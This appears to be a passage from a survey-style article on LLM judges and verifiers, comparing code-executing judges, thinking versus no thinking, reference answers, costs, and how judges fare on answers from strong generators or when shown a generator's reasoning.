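The safety scores in the table rose by 5 points even though the reward discourages code on safety questions, so some of the gains must come from training. To separate the effect of training from that of running code, Ran Xu and colleagues trained a control on the same data with code execution turned off. TIR-Judge beat the control on reasoning and instruction following, while the control did slightly better on chat and safety in RM-Bench. This comparison is the best evidence that running code helps, and the improvements are in the categories where one would expect them.

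In mathematics, the contribution of the code itself may be small. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that works through a solution both forwards from the question and backwards from the answer, and may call Python up to three times in each direction. They tested it by having it pick one of 128 solutions to each problem:

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
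|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Trained, without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Trained, with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

Of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500, Python accounts for 1.6, or eight of the 500 problems. On the Gaokao set, which uses Chinese university entrance questions, it accounts for 2.3 of the 5.5 points gained. When there were 64 solutions to choose from, Python added only 0.2 points on MATH500. Most of the improvement came from how the verifier organizes its checking and from the training.

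A small model benefits little from a code interpreter if it hasn't been trained to use one. Access to an interpreter left Qwen3-8B's average on PPE Correctness almost unchanged and lowered its CodeJudgeBench score from 60.8% to 54.9%. Only about 6% of the untrained model's programs had syntax or formatting errors, so these errors can't explain much of its disadvantage. More likely, its programs don't test the right things. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger model, gained 9 points on PPE's instruction-following pairs without special training, but lost about a point on JudgeBench. Ran Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes kept calling the tool until it hit the limit and failed to finish properly.

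Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had also added tools by prompting alone in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, and their results varied even more. On 310 pairs of competition programs, running the code raised a GPT-4o judge from 38% to 72%. The text-only judges all scored below 50%, apparently because they preferred GPT-4's style, and GPT-4 had written the wrong programs while people had written the right ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from overriding that bias. On easy programs, where judges already scored above 97%, the tools lowered their scores by up to 9 points. Running code also doesn't help when a judge has set up the wrong equation. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt did better without them.

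The benefit may also shrink as the generator gets stronger. Ran Xu and colleagues had judges choose among 16 solutions to each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Generator | One solution | Majority answer | RRM-7B's choice | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 6 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
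| R1-distilled 8B | 44 | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

With the two weaker generators, TIR-Judge is well ahead. It probably helps that AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which a short program can often find by brute force. With the two stronger generators, TIR-Judge does no better than the text-only judge or a majority vote, though there was less room for improvement.

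### What code can't check

A program can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't know. On RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge-Zero beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in mathematics, by 84.1% to 74.9%, but loses on factual questions, by 64.8% to 82.7%. Several of the judges that *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys have a search engine to look up facts. When Zhang and colleagues gave their verifier web search, it judged 66% of answers to trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for the untrained Qwen3-4B. The benefit depends on how good the judge was without search. In Findeis and colleagues' tests on long factual answers, search raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 81% with a minimal prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the Arena-Hard prompt.

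Many steps in a proof can't be settled by computation either. Suppose an answer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A judge that tests 0 to 39 will find a prime every time, and the claim fails at 40, where the value is 41². Here a longer test finds the error, but for a true claim about all numbers no finite test is a proof. (Theorem provers can check proofs in a formal language, which first requires a correct translation.)

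The hardest part of judging code is knowing what the output should be. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that writing complete tests, with inputs and correct outputs, is often as hard as solving the problem. A judge that misunderstands the task will write tests that pass programs with the same mistake. This probably explains why TIR-Judge still scores only around 70% on code, even though it can run every candidate program.

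A judge can run two programs on random inputs and look for a case where they differ. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, but it often misses the error. In the rounding example, the programs differ on only 5% of the numbers from 0.0 to 99.9 with one decimal place, so ten random tests would all miss the difference 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a model to read two programs and search for an input on which they disagree. They then ran 64 candidate programs per problem on such inputs and chose the one that most often agreed with the majority. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, this method had a success rate of 74.5%, compared with 62.8% for picking a candidate at random, 70.2% for using random inputs, and 68.4% for using model-written tests with outputs.

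With only two programs there is no majority output, and a disagreement proves only that at least one program is wrong. The disagreement still makes the judge's job much easier, because the judge has to find the right output for one small input instead of evaluating two whole programs.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) extends the idea to interactive software, such as browser games. A judge that played the game recognized 71.1% of broken requirements, while one that only read the code recognized 63.0%. The two were about equal at recognizing requirements that worked, at 92.1% and 91.0%.

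Incomplete tests also affect the labels used to score judges. Ma and colleagues describe a problem in which a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and add up their differences to get the largest possible total. Two programs passed every official test, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned the correct answer, 159, and the other returned 167, which no sequence of legal moves can reach. A benchmark built on those tests would have labeled both programs correct.

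## The same model with and without thinking

The gains of J1, RM-R1 and TIR-Judge combine the effects of reasoning and of the training that taught the judges to reason. Many models now let users turn long reasoning, usually called thinking, on or off, and comparing the two settings isolates its effect. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published by Shreyas Subramanian of Scale AI in November 2026, includes this comparison for two models on JudgeBench.

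### A small model and a large one

The small model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which runs on a laptop, and the large one is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. With thinking off, each outputs only a verdict and a probability. Subramanian gave nearly every judge each pair in both orders, averaged the two probabilities and took the verdict from the average. Guessing scores 50% under this rule. The table also has results for LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that test instruction following, and for 300 RewardBench 2 questions with four answers each.

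| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking off | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking on | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6, thinking off | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, thinking on | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking on | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |

With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model judges hard pairs about as well as GPT-5.6 does with thinking off. The table slightly understates the small model's gain because the thinking version was tested on each pair in only one order. The version without thinking scores 62.9% when it is also tested in a single order, so the gain is 21 points.

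The small model could use up to 4,000 tokens. When it ran out, which happened on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs, the program ended its reasoning and made it give a verdict. These forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the others, so the model had apparently often reached an answer well before the cutoff. The gap was much wider on LLMBar, where 70.9% of forced verdicts and 89.6% of the others were right. The pairs that exhaust the budget are probably harder, so these figures don't show how much a larger budget would help.

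The median judgment took 117 seconds on a shared laptop, about 170 times as long as one by Kev-4B, a decision model built on the same base model. Kev-4B scored 66.6% on JudgeBench, almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B without thinking. Kev-4B's weakness on hard pairs therefore comes from its lack of reasoning, not its output format.

Thinking also made GPT-5.6 less sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping them changed its verdict on 9.7% of the JudgeBench pairs with thinking off and on 1.4% with thinking on. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders must therefore have risen from about 80% to about 93%, a larger gain than the 9 points in the table. For Qwen3.5-4B without thinking, swapping changed 43.1% of the verdicts, so it must have judged only about 41% of the pairs correctly in both orders.

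### A reference answer in place of thinking

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 supplies the judge with a solution. With thinking on, it reads the question without seeing the candidates and writes a reference answer of at most three sentences. The judge, a decision model, then scores each candidate separately by the probability that its final answer agrees with the reference. The candidate with the higher probability wins.

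Subramanian tried this with 14 decision models. Here are six of them on JudgeBench:

| Decision model | Alone | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 93.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0 | 91.4 |
| DReX v1.5 | 69.1 | 90.3 |
| Clef-flash | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 88.0 |

With the reference answer, eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging the pairs itself with thinking on. Without it, the same eleven ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%, so a model's own ability evidently matters much less once it has the answer.

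This suggests that much of the benefit of thinking on hard pairs comes from the judge solving the question itself. It would also explain why the judges in Tan and colleagues' test scored about as well at judging answers as at solving the questions.

The reference also limits a judge's accuracy, much as the judge's own solution does. If the reference is correct for a share s of the questions, a judge that only matches answers can score at most s + (1 − s)/2, since guesses on the other pairs are right half the time under this scoring rule. d1-ultra scored 93.4%, so GPT-5.6 must have solved at least 86.8% of the questions, unless d1-ultra sometimes recognized that a reference was wrong.

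The judge is unlikely to overrule the reference often, since it is told the reference is "a trusted solution" and asked only whether the candidate agrees with it. If the reference is wrong, a correct candidate would probably lose to one with the same mistake. Subramanian didn't test deliberately wrong references, so the study doesn't show how often a decision model would reject one.

The experiment also doesn't separate thinking from knowledge. GPT-5.6 is much stronger than Kev-4B and has learned facts that a 4-billion-parameter model could never work out by reasoning. With the reference, Kev-4B rose from 66% to 86% on the knowledge pairs, and part of that rise must come from facts that GPT-5.6 supplied. A fairer test would have Qwen3.5-4B write the references with thinking on. If Kev-4B then scored about 84%, solving the question would account for nearly the whole effect.

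References work badly when a question has no single answer. On the RewardBench 2 questions about precise instructions, Kev-4B fell from 45% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On JudgeBench's coding pairs it rose from 57% to only 79%, compared with 91% in mathematics, probably because a few sentences about one program don't show whether another program works.

### Is thinking mostly solving?

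If thinking helps mainly by producing a solution, it should add little when the judge already has a correct one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as verifiers under this condition. Each model received a question, the correct answer and one attempt, and had to say whether the attempt was right. For mathematics problems, it usually got a full worked solution. Thirteen models did the task twice, once with 10 tokens for the verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens to reason first.

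In mathematics, 8 of the 13 models were more accurate without thinking. Where skipping it helped, accuracy on a single test rose by 2 to 7 points. This fits the idea that models use thinking mostly to solve the problem. A verifier that has the solution only needs to compare two final answers, and long reasoning can lead it away from the obvious verdict.

On tests of common sense and general knowledge, however, reasoning was better for 8 of the 13, although the verifiers again had the correct answer. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it reasoned. Laddha and colleagues argue that such inferences are hard to settle in ten tokens. But a verifier with the correct answer doesn't have to make the inference. More likely, the model needs a few steps to find what a rambling attempt finally concluded and match it to a bare answer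 label. (An 8-to-5 split is also weak evidence of a general pattern. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 8 of 13 would favor a given side 29% of the time.)

The LLMBar results support the same conclusion. LLMBar's pairs mostly test whether an answer does what the user asked, and many have no problem to solve. Yet thinking raised Qwen3.5-4B's single-order accuracy by 18 points, nearly as much as on JudgeBench, while GPT-5.6 gained only 2 points. A small model seems to need thinking to read the request and the answers carefully, while a strong model can do that without thinking and uses it mainly to solve the question. If so, the reference experiment explains most of the benefit of thinking for a strong judge, but less of it for a weak one.

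### Choosing among sixteen answers

A reference doesn't save much money when each question has only one pair of answers. At list prices, 1,000 JudgeBench judgments cost $6.76 with GPT-5.6 thinking and $4.47 with Kev-4B and a reference, though the study had to assume which of GPT-5.6's price tiers applied. Nearly all of the $4.47 is for writing the references. The saving grows when many answers share a question, because GPT-5.6 solves each question only once.

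Subramanian tested this on 180 questions from the PPE collection, with 16 answers each, some right and some wrong. A judge succeeds if the answer it ranks highest is correct.

| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Science | All | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.8 | 46.6 | 40.8 | 41.1 | – |
| GPT-5.6, thinking off | 75.3 | 86.4 | 61.6 | 74.4 | – |
| Jev, checklist of criteria | 76.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 | – |
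| Kev-4B with reference | 91.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 87.2 | $0.0049 |
| Jev with reference | 91.8 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 90.8 | $0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6, thinking on | 94.5 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 91.2 | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking on | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.6 | $0.1308 |

Jev with a reference does as well as GPT-5.6 with thinking and costs a sixteenth as much. Opus is somewhat better but costs about 26 times as much as Jev.

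The two GPT-5.6 rows also compare one model with and without thinking. Thinking added 19 points in mathematics and 26 in graduate-level science, but only 5 in knowledge. On 60 programming questions from the same collection, GPT-5.6 scored 85.1% without thinking and 80.4% with it. With so few questions, differences of less than about 13 points could be due to chance, so the programming result doesn't show that thinking hurts. But there is also no sign of the large gain that reasoning brought on JudgeBench's coding pairs in 2025.

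The scoring scale mattered as much as thinking did. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 6 in an earlier run, 10 to 15 of the 16 answers typically shared the top score, and Opus's success rate across all five subjects was 67.3%. On a scale from 1 to 100, it was 90.7%. A judge that can tell the answers apart may still look poor if the scale has too few scores to show the difference.

Subramanian also tried escalation from a decision model to Opus. He chose each confidence threshold on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest:

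| Test and first judge | First judge alone | With escalation | Opus alone | Pairs escalated | Cost compared with Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, Kev-4B | 65.3 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 67% | 70% |
| JudgeBench, Jev | 81.5 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 60% | 62% |
| JudgeBench, pplx-decider | 81.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 41% | 43% |
| LLMBar, pplx-decider | 90.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 17% | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, Jev | 82.0 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 0% | 2% |

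On JudgeBench, escalating randomly chosen pairs at the same rates would have given only 89.2% with Jev and 86.7% with pplx-decider, so their confidence does help find the errors. But the first judge is unsure about hard pairs so often that the saving is modest. On RewardBench 2, the questions used for tuning happened to be easier than the others, so the chosen threshold sent nothing to Opus and the system lost 8.5 points.

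### Thinking compared with better prompts

A user who can't afford long reasoning might try to get the same benefit from a better prompt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the options on three small Qwen3 models, using the original RewardBench. Most of its pairs are easier than JudgeBench's. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with each pair shown in both orders:

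| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all four parts | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Voting over several judgments | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| A rubric for each type of question | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| A reference by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
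| Thinking on | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised the score more than twice as much as adding seven examples to the prompt, and used less than a quarter of the compute. On the reasoning part, every prompt scored at least 10 points below thinking. The rubric beat thinking only on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the rubric can spell out. The prompt with a reference answer did best among the prompts, but the compute column leaves out the compute Claude used to write that answer.

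On the reasoning part, the judge was right only with thinking on 16.6% of the pairs and right only without it on 1.7%, so thinking fixed almost ten errors for every one it introduced. On ordinary chat the two figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking mostly replaced some errors with others.

The total compute figures understate how much thinking usually adds to the bill. On the reasoning part, total compute rose 2.5 times, but compute for generating output rose 7.3 times. With thinking off, most of the compute goes into reading the prompt, which is priced lower per token. GPT-5.6's list price is six times higher for output than for input, and at that ratio the bill would rise about fivefold. The published estimates also give the same input compute for all three model sizes, which can't be right, so even the ratios are rough. Output makes up 23% of the compute with thinking off, so that judge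 evidently wrote a short explanation, and the gain from thinking is over short reasoning rather than a bare verdict.

Neither thinking nor a reference is enough to make a very weak model judge well. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 46.6% on hard chat with thinking on, below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving this model references from Claude lowered its score on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 57.1%.

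Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, tried to draw more reasoning out of a model by prompting alone. The name stands for "Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique". The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explains the topic of the question in plain words for a beginner, looks for gaps in its explanation, and then gives a verdict. It does this ten times. In a last call, the same model reads all ten attempts, criticizes each one and settles on a final verdict. These are the scores on JudgeBench, with each pair shown in one order:

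| Stage | Accuracy | Correct pairs out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.6 | 226 |
| One explanation, then a verdict | 74.0 | 259 |
| Majority vote over ten | 77.7 | 272 |
| Critique of all ten | 78.6 | 275 |

Two thirds of the gain comes from writing a single explanation. Some of that may be due to the required answer format rather than reasoning, since Morandi estimates that the format alone adds about 3 points. Voting adds 13 correctly judged pairs, and the critique adds 3, a difference well within chance. Asking the judge to criticize itself within a single explanation gave only 70.4%, perhaps because it had already chosen an answer.

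Some of the paper's other figures don't fit together. The critique and the majority vote disagreed on 24 pairs, and Morandi reports that the critique was right on 18 of them, which would put it 12 pairs ahead instead of 3. The full method supposedly uses 47 times as many output tokens as a bare verdict. But the logged averages are 5 tokens for the verdict and about 5,500 for the ten attempts and the critique, or about 1,100 times as many. The accuracy gains by stage are plausible, but the token estimate is not usable. Morandi also didn't try Claude's built-in thinking mode, so it is unclear whether this elaborate prompt works better than turning that mode on.

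### Legal questions

Most of the large gains from thinking are in mathematics, science and logic. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, tested judges in a very different field. Their 1,331 pairs cover Chinese legal work, from recalling statutes and analysing evidence to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote grading criteria for the tasks, and human checkers confirmed which answer in each pair was better. For five models, the researchers compared judging with and without thinking, and they also tried adding a reference answer. Three models appear in both experiments or have a close relative there:

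| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 83.0 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 74.9 | – |

Thinking improved the performance of four models out of five, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it usually helps. But the changes range from −0.9 to +1.7 points, and differences that small on 1,331 pairs could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B gained less than 2 points from thinking here, compared with 19 on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

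Label noise can explain only part of this. Annotators who independently checked a sample of the pairs agreed on about 80% of them, so some labels are probably wrong or debatable, which makes any real gain look smaller. But the judges clearly had room to improve, because giving them a reference answer raised Opus's score by 5 points and Qwen3-14B's by 8.

A better explanation is that the judges lack facts, such as a statute's wording or the sentence a court imposed, as with JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. References helped most on tasks that depend on such facts. They raised Qwen3-14B's score from 76.6% to 90.7% on legal knowledge and GPT-5.2's from 78.9% to 93.9% on predicting decisions. On drafting documents, where many texts can be good, a reference lowered GPT-4o's score by 3 points and Kimi-K2.5's by 5.

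Having the judge write its own grading criteria first didn't help either. Four of the five models changed by about a point or less, and Kimi-K2.5 lost 9 points. The models tended to write general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, while the annotators named the specific legal points a good answer had to contain.

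## Judging answers from models as strong as the judge or stronger

If thinking helps a strong judge mainly by letting it solve the question, the judge should do worse on answers from a model that is as good at the questions as the judge is. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this with JudgeBench, which they built with 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly in both answer orders, but only 44.8% of its own.

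There are three possible causes. The judge may be unable to solve the question. The wrong answer may have fewer errors that a judge could notice without solving the question, such as contradictions or arithmetic slips. Or the judge may make the same mistake as the generator, so the wrong answer looks right to it.

A simple model shows how these causes combine. Suppose a judge solves a share s of the questions and always picks the right answer on those. When it fails to solve a question, there is a chance c that it has made the same mistake as the wrong answer, which it then picks. Otherwise it notices a visible error with probability v, and guesses if it doesn't. Its single-order accuracy is

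$$s + (1-s)(1-c)\,\frac{1+v}{2}$$

Some invented values show the size of the effects:

| Case | s | c | v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Harder questions | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 72% |
| Fewer visible errors | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 78% |
| More shared mistakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 72% |
| All three changes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 45% |

If the judge and the generator don't share mistakes, accuracy in this model can't fall below 50%. A score well below that therefore suggests that they do share mistakes, or that something else about the wrong answers leads the judge to pick them.

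### The pairs written by Claude

The mix of subjects explains almost none of Claude's drop. Claude's set has 154 knowledge, 51 reasoning, 34 mathematics and 31 coding pairs. If Claude had kept its accuracy in each subject, it would have scored 63.8% on this mix.

The selection of questions explains more, because it keeps only those that the generator answers inconsistently. Suppose a model always solves 60% of a set of questions, never solves 20%, and solves the other 20% half the time. It is right 70% of the time overall, but only 50% on the questions used to make the pairs. A second model with the same overall accuracy but unrelated weaknesses would still be right 70% of the time on those questions. The generator is therefore at a disadvantage as a judge, even if its answers are no harder to judge than other models' answers.

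The same selection removes the questions that the generator never solves. A model judging its own answers would be most likely to repeat its mistake on those questions, so JudgeBench probably understates the effect of shared mistakes.

GPT-4o's scores help to separate the disadvantage of judging one's own answers from the general difficulty of Claude's pairs. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, even though it was no longer judging its own answers. If judging its own pairs lowers either model's score by p points, and Claude's pairs lower every judge's score by h points, then h − p = 2.7 (GPT-4o's drop) and h + p = 19.5 (Claude's drop). This gives h = 11.1 and p = 8.4, each with a margin of about 6 points. On this rough estimate, somewhat more than half of Claude's drop comes from pairs that are harder for everyone. Claude's pairs could be harder because a stronger generator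 is inconsistent only on harder questions, because its wrong answers are more convincing, or both.

Tan and colleagues also suggest that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. On pairs of GPT-4o's answers, a scalar reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for Llama-3.1-8B itself and 56.6% for GPT-4o. But the two-order rule favors scalar models. If each model can judge some pairs reliably and guesses on the rest, the share it can judge reliably is only 25% for the reward model, compared with 21% for Llama and 42% for GPT-4o.

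Judges from 2026 have since scored both sets. The figure for GPT-6 Astra on Claude's pairs combines two groups of pairs that *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports separately, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports the figures for the four decision models. GPT-6 Astra was given each pair in one order, while the decision models were given both orders and their probabilities were averaged, so guessing scores 50% for every judge.

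| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude's pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | 94.8 | +1.7 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 78.3 | −5.4 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1 | 74.8 | −6.3 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 77.0 | −7.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 73.7 | −8.6 |

None of these judges wrote any of the answers, so the decision models' losses support the view that Claude's pairs are harder in general. GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned at low effort, lost no accuracy. A judge that can solve nearly every question itself has little need to look for visible errors and few chances to make the same mistake as an answer. But GPT-6 Astra is about two years newer than both generators and much stronger, so its result doesn't show how well a model judges answers from models as strong as itself.

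### Fifteen models checking each other's answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the question, the generator and the verifier separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each model answered each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions 64 times. They measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it. Each model then verified samples of every model's answers, explaining its assessment before calling each answer correct or incorrect.

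The researchers measured the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, a, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, r. The average of the two, balanced accuracy, also says how the verifier would do on hard pairs. Suppose it checks the two answers separately, picks the one it accepts, and flips a coin if both get the same verdict. Its expected accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - (1 - r)}{2} = \frac{a + r}{2}$$

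Harder questions mainly led verifiers to reject more right answers. One reason is that many verifiers solve the question themselves and compare the answer with their own solution, so a verifier that can't solve the question may reject a right answer. In a sample of GPT-4o's judgments on hard questions, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

Generator strength mainly affected r, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejects. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its balanced accuracy would fall from 84% to 58.5% between the two generators. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which every generator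 gave at least one wrong answer, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

Grading errors can't explain much of it either. They matter more with a strong generator, because it makes fewer real mistakes, so right answers make up a larger share of those marked wrong. But grading errors alone could lower r from 68% to 17% only if three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong were right. Zhou and colleagues also used other programs and two language models to recheck answers that the grading program had marked wrong.

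A better explanation is that the wrong answers of strong models have fewer visible errors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers had such errors. In the examples they studied, a strong model typically misses a case early and then reasons consistently from there.

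Shared mistakes may add to the effect, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family. The clearest evidence for shared mistakes comes from hard multiple-choice questions on reasoning, where the verifiers' balanced accuracy was below 50%. Suppose a verifier always solves such a question wrongly and accepts only answers that match its own. It then rejects every right answer. With three options, only two are wrong, so it also accepts about half the wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, two models that choose at random among the wrong ones rarely agree, and the figure rises to 44%. (The paper has this the wrong way round, crediting the verifier with a correct rejection when both models choose the same wrong option.)

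Real models don't choose among wrong options at random, so the overlap could well be larger. *JEV-as-a-Judge* provides some indirect evidence. On GPT-4o's JudgeBench pairs, the decision model JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 24, and both were wrong on 15 of the same pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about five. Wrong labels and questions that are hard for every model must account for part of the excess.

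Verifiers that are better at solving questions are generally better at checking answers, but not at every level of difficulty. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Evidently a verifier can be able to solve a problem and still miss the error in somebody else's solution, so the simple model above overestimates verifiers in that respect.

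Zhou and colleagues tested when a weak verifier is good enough by having Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o filter out answers they considered wrong, then measuring how much this raised the share of right answers among the rest. Qwen2.5-7B raised it about as much as GPT-4o did on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. But in those cases neither verifier raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points, so the weak verifier mostly matches the strong one when filtering helps little.

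Filtering worked best with weaker generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterward. With a good verifier, a cheaper generator may therefore be enough.

Most of these verifiers write only a short explanation, but Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on. These two models rejected more wrong answers as the problems got easier, which the other verifiers didn't do consistently. The two models still rejected fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger, but the decline was smaller than for the other verifiers. Long reasoning seems to reduce a strong generator's advantage but not remove it.

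### Letting the judge read the generator's reasoning

A judge could also look for errors in the generator's own chain of reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this helps verdict-only judges, which write no reasoning of their own. The judges saw a question with either the final answer alone or the answer and its reasoning, and had to say whether they were certain that the answer was correct.

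The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for a weak generator (Qwen3-8B) and a strong one (DeepSeek-V3.1). Each cell gives the percentage with the answer alone, then with the reasoning added. Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The table converts this to a share of wrong answers and adds balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
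|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 67 → 55 | 23 → 91 | 76 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 79 → 77 | 17 → 87 | 88 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 73 → 76 | 18 → 94 | 80 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 81 → 74 | 12 → 63 | 90 → 57 |

With the weak generator, the reasoning misled the weak judge and made two of the three strong judges much more critical. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so a judge can raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Claude rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%, and its balanced accuracy fell. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

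With the strong generator, the reasoning misled all of them. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it saw nothing else and 87% when it also saw how DeepSeek had reached them. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted most of the wrong answers, and no judge was far above chance. (The comparison between generators is less secure than the one between the two conditions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions varies from 23% to 45% across the study's experiments, so the questions evidently weren't always the same.)

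In mathematics, too, seeing a model's reasoning can lead a judge to accept more wrong answers, and an agreement score may hide this. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 95.6% of 500 school arithmetic problems. Seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key from 66.4% to 95.0%, but GPT-4o also accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers instead of 5. On a harder set with 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

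Much of this seems to depend on how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the boiling point of water, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39% when they came at the end, though the statements had no bearing on whether the answers were right.

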